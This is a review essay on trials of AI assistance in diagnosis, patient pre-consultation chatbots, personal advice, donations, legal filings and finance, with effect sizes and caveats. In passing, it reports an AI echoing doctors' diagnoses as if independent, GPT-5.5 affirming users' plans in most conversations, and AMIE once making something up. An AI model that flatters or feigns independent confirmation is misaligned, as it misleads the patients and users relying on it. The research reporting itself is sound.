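Doctors may get more from an AI if it has to compare its reasoning with theirs. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this with 70 American doctors between December 2024 and January 2025. They used the same six cases and scoring scheme as the 2023 diagnosis trial, but gave GPT-4 detailed instructions on how to work with a doctor.

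In the AI-first group, 27 doctors saw the AI's assessment before giving their own. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors answered using their normal resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the chat. The AI could then produce a synthesis that listed where the two assessments agreed and disagreed, criticised each diagnosis and invited further discussion.

| | Average score | Difference from doctors without AI |
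|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% | |
| AI second | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI first | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| AI alone | 87% | |

The AI's median score was higher, at about 90%, but its results were not detectably different from those of either group of doctors using it.

The trial had no separate group without AI. The 75% comes from the AI-second group's own first answers, so that group's improvement may partly reflect a second look at the case. The AI-first result doesn't have this problem, because it compares two randomly assigned groups.

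The AI's second opinion was also less independent than Everett and colleagues intended. They had told it to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers. But in a sample of cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen any doctor's answers. A doctor could therefore have mistaken a repetition of her own opinion for independent confirmation.

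This may help explain why the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that matter most to a patient. The order made no detectable difference to the total score.

In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8% after doctors consulted the AI. Nearly all the drops were one point out of four. Almost every doctor reported that the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses.

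### A single suggestion from GPT-5

Newer trials have also found benefits when doctors could not discuss the advice with the AI. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 participants from nine countries, mostly kidney specialists, completed 556 evaluations of difficult kidney cases. The 53 people in the AI group gave their diagnoses, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could then revise their answers. The other 44 worked without AI.

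Participants could name three diagnoses. The right one was among them in 57.5% of cases with GPT-5 and 37.2% without it. After adjustment, the odds of naming the right diagnosis were 2.8 times as high with GPT-5 (1.5 to 5.2). GPT-5 alone was right in 77.1% of cases.

The main problem was that doctors often did not accept good advice. When their first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected it in 85 of 178 cases (48%). Only one of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 appear to be all the answers that started out right, including those where GPT-5 was right too, so the figure shows that losses were rare in this trial but doesn't establish that doctors reliably resist wrong advice.

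Before they saw GPT-5's suggestions, doctors in the AI group had the right diagnosis in 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% in the group without AI. They may have made less effort because they knew that help was coming. If so, the rise from 25.4% to 57.5% exaggerates the benefit, and the 20-point gap between 57.5% and 37.2% is a better estimate. First answers in the AI-second group of Everett and colleagues could have been less accurate for the same reason.

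### An assistant that listens to the consultation

In all the trials above, someone else had already gathered the facts. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), doctors gathered them themselves. In April and May 2025, 13 family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. In the other 120, the doctors had no help of any kind.

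After adjustment, doctors included the right diagnosis among their three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (2.7 to 22.6). Assisted consultations took 11% longer. Doctors with the assistant did not do detectably better or worse than the assistant alone.

The assistant also ran silently during the unassisted consultations, which let the researchers check for overreliance. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of assisted consultations. This figure overstates overreliance, because doctors made the same mistake in 38.8% of unassisted consultations, where they couldn't see the suggestion. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (−2.7 to 36.8).

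The assistant seemed to help most with the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points, and to do harm in the easiest quarter, where accuracy fell by 8. Doctors may have few errors to correct on easy cases and many right answers to lose, which would explain this pattern. But Cusacovich and colleagues classed cases as easy if unassisted doctors did well on them. Some of those doctors were probably lucky, which would make the assisted group look worse on these cases even if the assistant did no harm.

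The trial needs repeating by an independent team because it included only 13 doctors and the researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

### What wrong advice does to doctors

In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how much wrong AI advice worsens doctors' diagnoses. Between June and August 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside their normal resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

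Doctors given the flawed recommendations averaged 73.3% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the flawed recommendations lowered the score by 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7). Doctors who received them made the right first-choice diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

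If the flawed advice lowered scores only on the three cases that contained errors, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. However, the trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without AI. Some of the loss may therefore have occurred because doctors didn't receive helpful advice, rather than because the AI persuaded them to abandon right answers. An AI that is wrong in half of its cases is also much worse than those in the other trials.

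Experience partly protects doctors against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were static and concerned images, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a conversation.

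Warnings can help as well. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one on 72 AI-trained doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, and a traffic light showing how accurate each recommendation was likely to be. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (1.4 to 13.9).

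The traffic light was based on the average rating of three models from different families, so it gave doctors something like a second opinion on the advice. It may work less well outside the experiment, because other models might easily find a planted error but share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own.

### Why the results differ

The trials varied in several ways at once, so no single explanation can be isolated.

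| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Other resources allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | Yes |
| Goh and colleagues, treatment | 36% | 43% | 44% | Yes |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87% | Yes |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 62% | 75% | No detectable difference from doctors | No |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 77% | None in the group without AI |

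In the two trials by Goh and colleagues, the estimated gain from GPT-4 was 2 points for diagnosis and 6.5 points for treatment. The difference could be due to chance, so the trials don't establish that GPT-4 helps with treatment but not with diagnosis. The treatment trial also included some questions about diagnosis, and GPT-4 raised scores on those by 12.1 points (3.1 to 21.0), more than on questions about treatment.

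**Comparison group.** The two largest gains in the table come from trials where doctors without AI had nothing else to consult, so part of the benefit may have been help they would normally get from a reference site. The benefit can be smaller when the comparison group uses a search engine. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 20 clinicians and 302 published cases. Clinicians' lists of ten possible diagnoses included the right one in 44.4% of cases with a search engine and 51.7% with AMIE, Google's medical AI.

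In the diagnosis trial by Goh and colleagues, the final diagnosis counted for only 2 of 19 points. The odds that it was at least partly right were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, though the confidence interval (0.9 to 4.0) is also consistent with no benefit. A real improvement in diagnosis could therefore have had little effect on the main score.

A score that gives credit if any of three diagnoses is right has the opposite bias. A doctor can add the AI's suggestion to her list without giving up her own, so accepting advice often raises her score and rarely lowers it. In the Madrid trial, the gain was smaller and less certain when only the first diagnosis counted (9.2 points, −1.0 to 20.1). In the kidney trial, the gain was still large. The first diagnosis was right in 51.5% of cases with GPT-5 and 33.0% without it.

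Everett and colleagues credit their structured exchange for the improvement over the 2023 trial. Their explanation is supported by the fact that both trials used the same cases and produced similar scores for doctors without AI and for the AI alone. But the trials enrolled different doctors, and 39% of those in the newer trial used generative AI every week, compared with 16% in 2023. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to either the ordinary chatbot or the structured one would show whether the structure caused the improvement.

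Goh and colleagues suggested that training doctors to write better prompts might improve their performance. The evidence for this is mixed. According to Barone and colleagues, a later analysis of doctors' chat logs found that no approach to prompting was associated with higher scores, whether doctors pasted in the entire case, copied parts of it, wrote summaries or typed short searches.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial of 60 doctors trained to use AI, found a much larger benefit than the trials in the table. Bentegeac and colleagues give its result as 71.4% with AI and 42.6% without, and see it as a sign that preparation matters. However, all 60 doctors had received the training, so the trial can't separate the effect of the training from that of the AI. They also had far more room to improve than doctors who start at 74%.

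**Model generation.** Doctors do not seem to need a stronger model to benefit, since Everett's doctors improved with a version of GPT-4. A stronger model is also not enough to bring them level with the AI alone, as doctors using GPT-5 were still about 20 points behind it. Doctors can gain from a better model only if they recognise when it is right, and in the kidney trial they missed about half of their chances to do so.

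### How much conversation the trials contained

Of the five trials in the table, only the two by Goh and colleagues and the one by Everett and colleagues let doctors have a multi-turn conversation with the AI. Doctors in these trials could still type a short search and read the answer without conversing further. In the structured trial, 17 of the 70 doctors entered only what the procedure required. Of these 17, 14 were in the AI-second group, and all 14 still changed their answers after reading the AI's output.

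Replying to the AI was sometimes useful. In one exchange, the AI said a patient had a fever, and the doctor objected that the case did not mention one. The AI agreed that 99.6°F (37.6°C) was technically not a fever and withdrew the claim. But the trial did not measure how much such exchanges improved the final answers.

The kidney trial offered one fixed suggestion per case. Qazi and colleagues likewise tested prepared recommendations that doctors could choose to read. The Madrid assistant updated its suggestions throughout the consultation, but the doctor talked to the patient, not to the assistant.

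None of these trials randomly assigned some doctors to discuss the advice with the AI and others only to read it. The large gain in the kidney trial shows that doctors can benefit without discussing the advice. But that trial's cases, model and comparison group all differed from those in the trials with a conversation, so comparing their results doesn't show whether discussion adds to the benefit.

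### From written cases to patients

Written cases, like exam questions, leave out the work of gathering the facts. If nobody checks for a stiff neck, an AI can't take it into account. Bentegeac and colleagues point out that written cases also present selected information around a single diagnosis, whereas real records are fragmented and contain irrelevant details.

Vignettes could make AI look more useful than it would be in practice, particularly since models learn partly from text that resembles them. They could also understate its value, because a tired doctor at the end of a shift may overlook things that a volunteer with ten minutes per case would notice.

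The Madrid trial comes closer to real practice, but its simulated patients could describe only the symptoms in their scripts, and doctors could not order blood tests or scans. In the Oxford trial, simulated patients were also easier to help than real people.

Higher scores do not necessarily mean healthier patients. A longer list of possible diagnoses might lead to an earlier diagnosis, or to more tests that find nothing. Doctors' opinions of the AI can't show whether patients benefit either. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), five doctors in Israel asked three AI systems about dilemmas from their own practice, with up to ten questions on each. Their satisfaction with the answers was unrelated to whether the cited literature was accurate or relevant.

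## What AI conversations change in real decisions

The trials with doctors scored answers to written or simulated cases. In real decisions, researchers can observe what people do, such as which drugs a doctor prescribes or how much money someone gives away, but it is harder to find out whether they chose well. An AI influences a decision if the person would have chosen differently without it. It improves the decision only if the choice made with it is better, and few studies of real decisions have a standard for judging which choice is better.

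### A chatbot before the doctor's appointment

Chen and colleagues found that patients with a chatbot received fewer prescriptions and more tests. They ran the experiment at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June and early July 2025. Patients booked online, usually about a day ahead. For 117 randomly selected doctors, a random half of the bookings came with a link to a chatbot, a general-purpose language model adapted for healthcare. The main analysis covers 11,666 completed visits to these doctors.

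Patients used the chatbot before only 17.1% of the visits for which they had access. The logs contain 1,192 turns from 956 visits, so the patient sent a single message in at least three-quarters of those visits. The experiment is therefore mostly evidence about one tailored reply rather than a long conversation.

The chatbot usually raised treatment and testing itself. Patients mentioned ordinary medicines in 11.4% of turns and tests in 8.5%, but the chatbot brought up each in nearly 60% of its replies. When it discussed medicines, it usually added a warning (69.7% of the time for ordinary medicines, 87.6% for antibiotics and 90.8% for traditional Chinese medicine). When it recommended tests, it gave no warning 94.5% of the time.

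What happened at the appointments matched this advice. On average, 87% of visits led to a prescription and 23% included a diagnostic test.

| Outcome of the visit | Effect of offering the chatbot | Estimated effect of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | −2.2 points | −13 points |
| Antibiotics | −1.5 points | −9 points |
| Any diagnostic test | +2.7 points | +16 points |
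| Return visit within two weeks | −1.2 points | −7 points |

Spending on medicines fell slightly, and total spending did not detectably change.

The effect of offering the chatbot is called the intention-to-treat effect. It is estimated by comparing all visits where patients had access to the chatbot, whether or not they opened the link, with all visits where they did not. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because users were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital, and such patients might receive fewer prescriptions even without the chatbot.

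If the offer had no effect on patients who ignored it, the whole difference must come from the 17.1% who used the chatbot:

**effect of using it = effect of offering it / share who used it = −4.6 / 0.171 ≈ −27 points**

That assumption may not quite hold. The hospital also sent patients a message encouraging them to use the chatbot, and some may have asked a different AI instead. A 27-point fall is large for what was usually one reply, so the effect of the offer is the safer figure.

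The changes occurred mainly among doctors who said they were open to what patients had learned elsewhere. Prescribing of traditional Chinese medicine and antibiotics fell most among doctors who had prescribed them heavily before the experiment. Doctors did not treat their other patients differently. Three to six months later, patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 points more likely to have a test when they came back, though the evidence for this is weak. The difference in prescribing had disappeared.

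Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's caution to developers' fear of legal liability, since a developer could be sued over a harmful drug but pays nothing for an unnecessary test. They gave the patients' first messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All recommended tests freely, but the share of medicine mentions that were recommendations without a warning ranged from 10% to 56%. Medical evidence alone would not produce such a wide range, so developers' choices probably matter. This doesn't establish that fear of liability is the motive, because a doctor who had not examined the patient might also suggest tests and warn against self-medication.

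### Why the patients' benefit is unknown

Chen and colleagues did not establish whether patients were better off, and nobody assessed which drugs and tests each patient needed. Doctors in China are widely thought to overprescribe antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicine, so the fall in prescribing may be an improvement. The fall in return visits is harder to interpret, because patients may have recovered sooner or felt less need to come back, and the estimate is too uncertain to rule out chance.

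The patient survey was also inconclusive. Among respondents, 83.3% of those offered the chatbot were very satisfied with their visit, compared with about 86% of the others, and 84.5% intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90%. Yet 84% of the respondents who used the chatbot rated it very helpful. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and hospital records showed no difference between the groups in whether patients bought their medicines or completed their tests. Lower compliance could also be good or bad, depending on the doctor's advice.

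### Following advice on health, work and relationships

At the hospital, the chatbot's advice had to go through a doctor. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examines advice that people could act on themselves. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK adults. Each talked to GPT-4o (the May 2024 version) for 20 minutes. Participants were randomly assigned to nine groups. Eight groups discussed their health, career or relationships, and the ninth talked about hobbies. Each of the eight used a different version of the chatbot. The versions differed in how much their instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions called for concrete steps, and whether the model had personal information about the participant.

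Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Giving the model personal information raised the share from 73.6% to 77.7%. The other two variations made no detectable difference.

In a study by Luettgau and colleagues, people followed advice on serious matters almost as readily as advice on trivial ones. More than 60% followed advice that an AI judge rated as high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. The researchers see this as a possible sign of poor calibration, but calibrated reliance depends on whether the advice is right, which they did not score. A filter also removed potentially harmful replies before participants saw them, so the study could not test whether people would reject dangerous advice. People do reject some bad advice. *Tailored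 to you* (2026) reports an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted an AI's moral advice when it was poorly justified.

Following the advice brought no measurable benefit. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal issue felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but by the follow-up the two groups' well-being was about the same. People who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but so did people who followed advice about hobbies. Those who act on advice may be more motivated to change things. In every group, about 6% to 8% of people scored noticeably worse on short questionnaires for depression or anxiety.

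The study compared people who got personal advice from a chatbot with people who chatted with one about hobbies, so it had no comparison group without AI. It also relied on participants' own reports of whether they had followed the advice. Well-being after three weeks is a crude measure of how good a decision was, because someone may be more anxious at first after taking good advice to leave a bad job, or relieved after taking bad advice to ignore a debt.

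### Sharing real money with a charity

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied decisions about real money in an experiment with 572 participants. About 150 of them served as advisers. The rest decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation, knowing that the researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Before deciding, they discussed the split with GPT-5.5 or a human adviser, or received no advice.

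| Advice | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| From GPT-5.5 | £25.8 | £21.9 to £29.7 |
| From another participant | £28.3 | £24.5 to £32.2 |
| None | £30.4 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

People rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but the differences in donations could be due to chance. This is only weak evidence that AI advice has no effect, because the figures are also consistent with the AI lowering donations by up to about £10, a third of the average without advice. Five people changed their planned donation by more than £50 after talking to an AI or human adviser, and four of them lowered it.

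Persuasion experiments usually instruct the AI to argue for a position. Maier and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 no such instruction, and it mostly went along with what people already wanted. It affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When it suggested a donation, it averaged £36.7, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.9. Yet when the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. The conversation appears to have changed the AI's advice more than it changed the person's donation.

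The experiment can't measure decision quality because there was no correct donation. But it shows that a chatbot can win people's trust without detectably changing what they do.

### Automatic alerts in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence on how AI advice affects patients' health comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, but the AI there doesn't hold a conversation. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship. As an officer fills in a patient's electronic record, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o. A green mark means no concern, a yellow one offers advice the officer may open, and a red one brings up an alert the officer must read before continuing. The officer can change the notes and get a new assessment.

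The automatic version checks every visit, but Penda had previously tried one that gave feedback only when officers clicked a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that officers used that earlier version in only about 60% of visits and often ignored good suggestions.

In a quality-improvement study, not a randomized trial, Korom's team, which included OpenAI staff, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the automatic version. Doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

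*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics. Between April and July 2025, 103 clinical officers worked either with or without AI Consult. The main outcome, expert-judged treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

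After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate changed direction. The odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the AI as without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, which may explain the reversal. The AI's effect may have been anywhere from preventing 13 failures per 1,000 patients to causing one. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

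The AI did improve the records. In a sample of 2,000 visits, officers with the AI had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and similarly higher odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. Better records don't necessarily mean better care, since an alert may prompt an officer to write down something she had already considered.

Officers also made limited use of good advice, as in the kidney trial. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's response was justified only 28% of the time.

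Individual patients may still have benefited a lot. In Michigan Public (2026), a Penda clinician says that without the tool she would have sent one child home. Instead, she referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. Such cases could be too rare to affect the trial's average.

### Going to court without a lawyer

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers US federal civil cases other than those brought by prisoners. The share in which at least one side had no lawyer had been about 11% for two decades, but reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Nearly all of the increase came from people bringing cases rather than defending them. In a random sample of complaints, some of them written by lawyers, the share with AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026.

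Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that these figures can't prove AI caused the increase. Shah and Levy also say they have not identified a causal effect, although they find the rise hard to explain without AI.

More people reached court, but those without lawyers still won less than 1% of their cases that ended within 180 days. Among these cases, settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, dismissals rose from 60% to 63%, and clear losses fell from 19% to 13%. If the win rate stays the same as the number of cases grows, more people will win, but more will also pay the $405 filing fee and lose.

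*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared complaints by people without lawyers according to whether the writing resembled AI text. It covered civil rights cases and a mixed group of claims under other federal laws. Among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1% of those with AI-like complaints and 53.6% of the others, even though the AI-like complaints cited more legal sources. The study detected no difference in how often plaintiffs won.

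AI may not have caused the extra dismissals. People with weak cases may be more likely to use it, perhaps because no lawyer would take them on. Cohen-Sasson also had to infer AI use from features such as vocabulary and sentence length, so people probably wrote some of the AI-like complaints without AI. Without AI, some of the people who used it would have hired a lawyer, some would have written a worse complaint and some would not have sued, so it is unclear what their results should be compared with. Neither study includes the conversations, so we can't tell whether the AI encouraged people to sue or warned them that they would probably lose.

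### Conversations about money

Research on conversational financial advice mostly uses invented investors or measures beliefs rather than decisions. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, a 2025 laboratory study, participants discussed stocks with an AI adviser while playing investors with written life stories, rather than investing their own savings. Financial experts had scored how well each stock suited each investor, so the researchers could judge both the advice and the participants' choices against those scores.

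*Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026) covers three online studies of conversations meant to correct financial misconceptions. In the second, the researchers excluded 24% of the people assigned to a multi-turn conversation and at most 5% of any other group, partly because some people in the conversation group had sent too few relevant messages. Those who remained in that group may have been more interested in the subject, which makes the comparison less reliable than random assignment would suggest.

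Another study, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, collected questions about money from real people and simulated the outcomes for users who received the AI's advice. Many of the simulated users retired with more than $1 million, whereas about 40% of the people who wrote the questions had less than $10,000 in savings. We can't credit the AI with this gap, because real people may not follow such advice for decades or be able to afford it. As at the Chinese hospital, the AI often raised topics that people had not. It mentioned keeping money readily available in 83% of its answers, though only 6% of users had asked about it.

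### Why few studies measure outcomes

Serious outcomes are rare, so a study needs many people to detect a change in them. Suppose that 2% of patients have a treatment failure, as at Penda, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. If they divide patients equally into two groups, the standard formula gives these approximate numbers:

| Failure rate with the AI | Patients needed in total |
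|---|---|
| 1.0% | 4,600 |
| 1.5% | 22,000 |
| 1.8% | 146,000 |

A trial that randomly assigns clinicians instead of patients needs more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting modest effects on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend their trial.

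If only 17.1% of people offered a chatbot use it, the average effect of the offer is 17.1% of the effect on users, so a trial needs about 34 times as many people (1 / 0.171²) as it would if everyone used the chatbot. The Chinese hospital experiment was large enough to detect changes in prescribing, which is common, but far too small to detect a modest change in a rare complication.

Errors rated by experts are more common than deaths, so researchers can study them with fewer patients. At Penda, however, the experts worked from notes that the AI had helped improve. Examining each patient independently would avoid this problem but cost more than reading the notes.

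## Forms of dialogue that help or harm

Most of the chatbots described so far waited for a question and then answered it. Developers can change who asks the questions, when the person sees the AI's opinion, whether the AI presents more than one side, and what they train the model to achieve. Experiments with people support some of these changes, but most of those experiments didn't measure the quality of real decisions.

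### The AI asks the questions

In the Oxford trial, people often left out facts that the model needed. A chatbot that runs the interview can ask for those facts, and Google designed AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) to do this. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, *The Lancet*, October 2026) reports a test of AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston from April to November 2025.

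Patients typed to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Throughout the chat, AMIE kept a summary of the case, a list of possible diagnoses, a list of missing facts and a draft plan, and it used these to choose its next question. The conversation had five stages:

1. AMIE asks what is wrong.
2. It takes a history, with questions that depend on the diagnoses it is considering.
3. It asks more questions to tell those diagnoses apart, then summarises what it has understood so that the patient can correct it.
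4. It presents possible diagnoses as topics to raise with the doctor.
5. It answers questions until the patient ends the chat.

The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the appointment. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 patients and then on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which replied faster.

Of the 100 patients who finished a chat, 98 went to their appointment. Eight weeks later, three doctors worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. It was AMIE's first suggestion in 56% of cases, among its first three in 75% and somewhere on its list in 90%. Doctors who had read the transcript said in a survey that it helped them prepare for 33 of 44 visits. In 57% of those visits, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

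The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether these changes were improvements. The final diagnoses were also not fully independent of AMIE, because the clinic's doctors usually had its list before they made their own diagnosis. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the doctors' diagnosis. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in those cases, perhaps because they were simpler or because some doctors adopted its suggestion.

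Other doctors compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinic's doctors, without knowing which were which. They found the diagnoses about equally good and the plans about equally safe, but the clinic doctors' plans were more practical and better value for money. The clinic's doctors had examined the patients and could read their records and AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat.

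A doctor watched every chat with AMIE live and spoke to the patient afterwards to correct any errors. No chat met the criteria for being stopped. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that AMIE made something up in one conversation and that clinical information was added in five. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that up to six chats needed a correction or addition. A doctor later rated one conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer, which made the patient anxious.

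Clinic staff had screened out anyone who needed emergency care, so the study can't show whether AMIE would have sent the woman with the sudden headache to hospital. It also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study, and many of the researchers work for Google. The title of the company's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), is more hopeful than the study's design can support, because the evidence on relationships comes mainly from interviews with 20 patients and ten doctors. The researchers are cautious about other uses and write that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

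Earlier tests of AMIE used trained actors as patients. According to Brodeur and colleagues, AMIE matched or outperformed primary care doctors in those tests, but the doctors had to consult by typing, which they don't normally do. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, extended AMIE to treatment over several visits, again in simulated consultations. Real patients have trusted AMIE less than actors did. Fewer than half of those in Boston thought AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy.

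### A randomized trial of a pre-consultation chatbot

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of PreA, a chatbot that runs on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. PreA asks about the patient's history, suggests one to three diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, proposes tests and writes a report for the specialist. Patients at two hospitals in western China were randomly assigned to use PreA alone, to use it with help from staff or not to use it. The analysis covers 2,069 patients and 111 specialists.

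Patients who used PreA alone had about nine turns with it, over 3.5 minutes. Their specialist consultations then averaged 3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41 minutes for patients who had not used it. Help from staff made no detectable difference.

The specialists also spent about 11 seconds longer reading PreA's reports than the control reports, so their net saving was a little over a minute per patient. Patients spent more time overall, at 6.6 minutes (3.5 with PreA and 3.1 with the specialist). Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, also notes that part of the saving is work moved onto patients. He adds that a shorter visit is not obviously better when visits are already so brief.

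Specialists rated PreA's reports more useful than the control group's (3.69 against 1.73 out of 5). But the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any medical history would have scored higher. Patients who used PreA also found it easier to communicate with the specialist (3.99 against 3.44), though they knew which group they were in.

To check whether PreA had influenced specialists' decisions, Tao and colleagues trained software to tell from a specialist's notes whether the patient had used PreA. The software did little better than guessing, which they take as evidence that specialists did not simply copy the chatbot. This result is also a reason to doubt that PreA improved the specialists' decisions, because better diagnoses or tests should have left some trace in the notes. Yet 72 of the 111 specialists found PreA useful for making decisions, and 63 of those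 72 named its suggested diagnoses as one of its most valuable features.

This analysis may have missed an effect as small as the change of a few percentage points in prescribing seen in the larger Sichuan experiment. The PreA trial also did not check diagnoses against later results or record harm to patients.

Even if PreA did improve decisions, the questioning might not be the reason. The review *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* notes that the reports contained diagnoses and tests as well as the history, so the trial tested all of these together. A trial that gave some specialists only the history would separate their effects. Chitla, Cui and Li (2026), in *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics*, have registered a field experiment in China to look for distortions in doctors' decisions when AI writes the intake notes.

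Basu wants such tools to flag anything they may have missed or can't support, and to pass uncertain cases to a clinician. He also notes that PreA's developers had technical support from the Chinese company Tencent and are discussing commercial licences.

### How many questions are enough

An AI that leads the conversation also has to decide when to stop asking questions. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of questions in a simulation. One model plays the doctor, another plays the patient, and a third returns the results of examinations and tests. The doctor has a fixed number of exchanges with the other two before it must give a diagnosis.

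With GPT-4 as the doctor, accuracy rose from 25% with ten exchanges to 52% with 20, then fell slightly with 30. Unlike the people in Bowman's experiment, the model did not choose when to stop, so the increase from ten to 20 exchanges probably did cause the improvement.

Schmidgall and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had too little information after ten exchanges and struggled with the amount of text after 30. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the best number of exchanges for a current model may be quite different. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it played the patient itself (52%) than when a weaker model did (46%), probably because the weaker model gave less detailed answers. Real patients may give even less detail.

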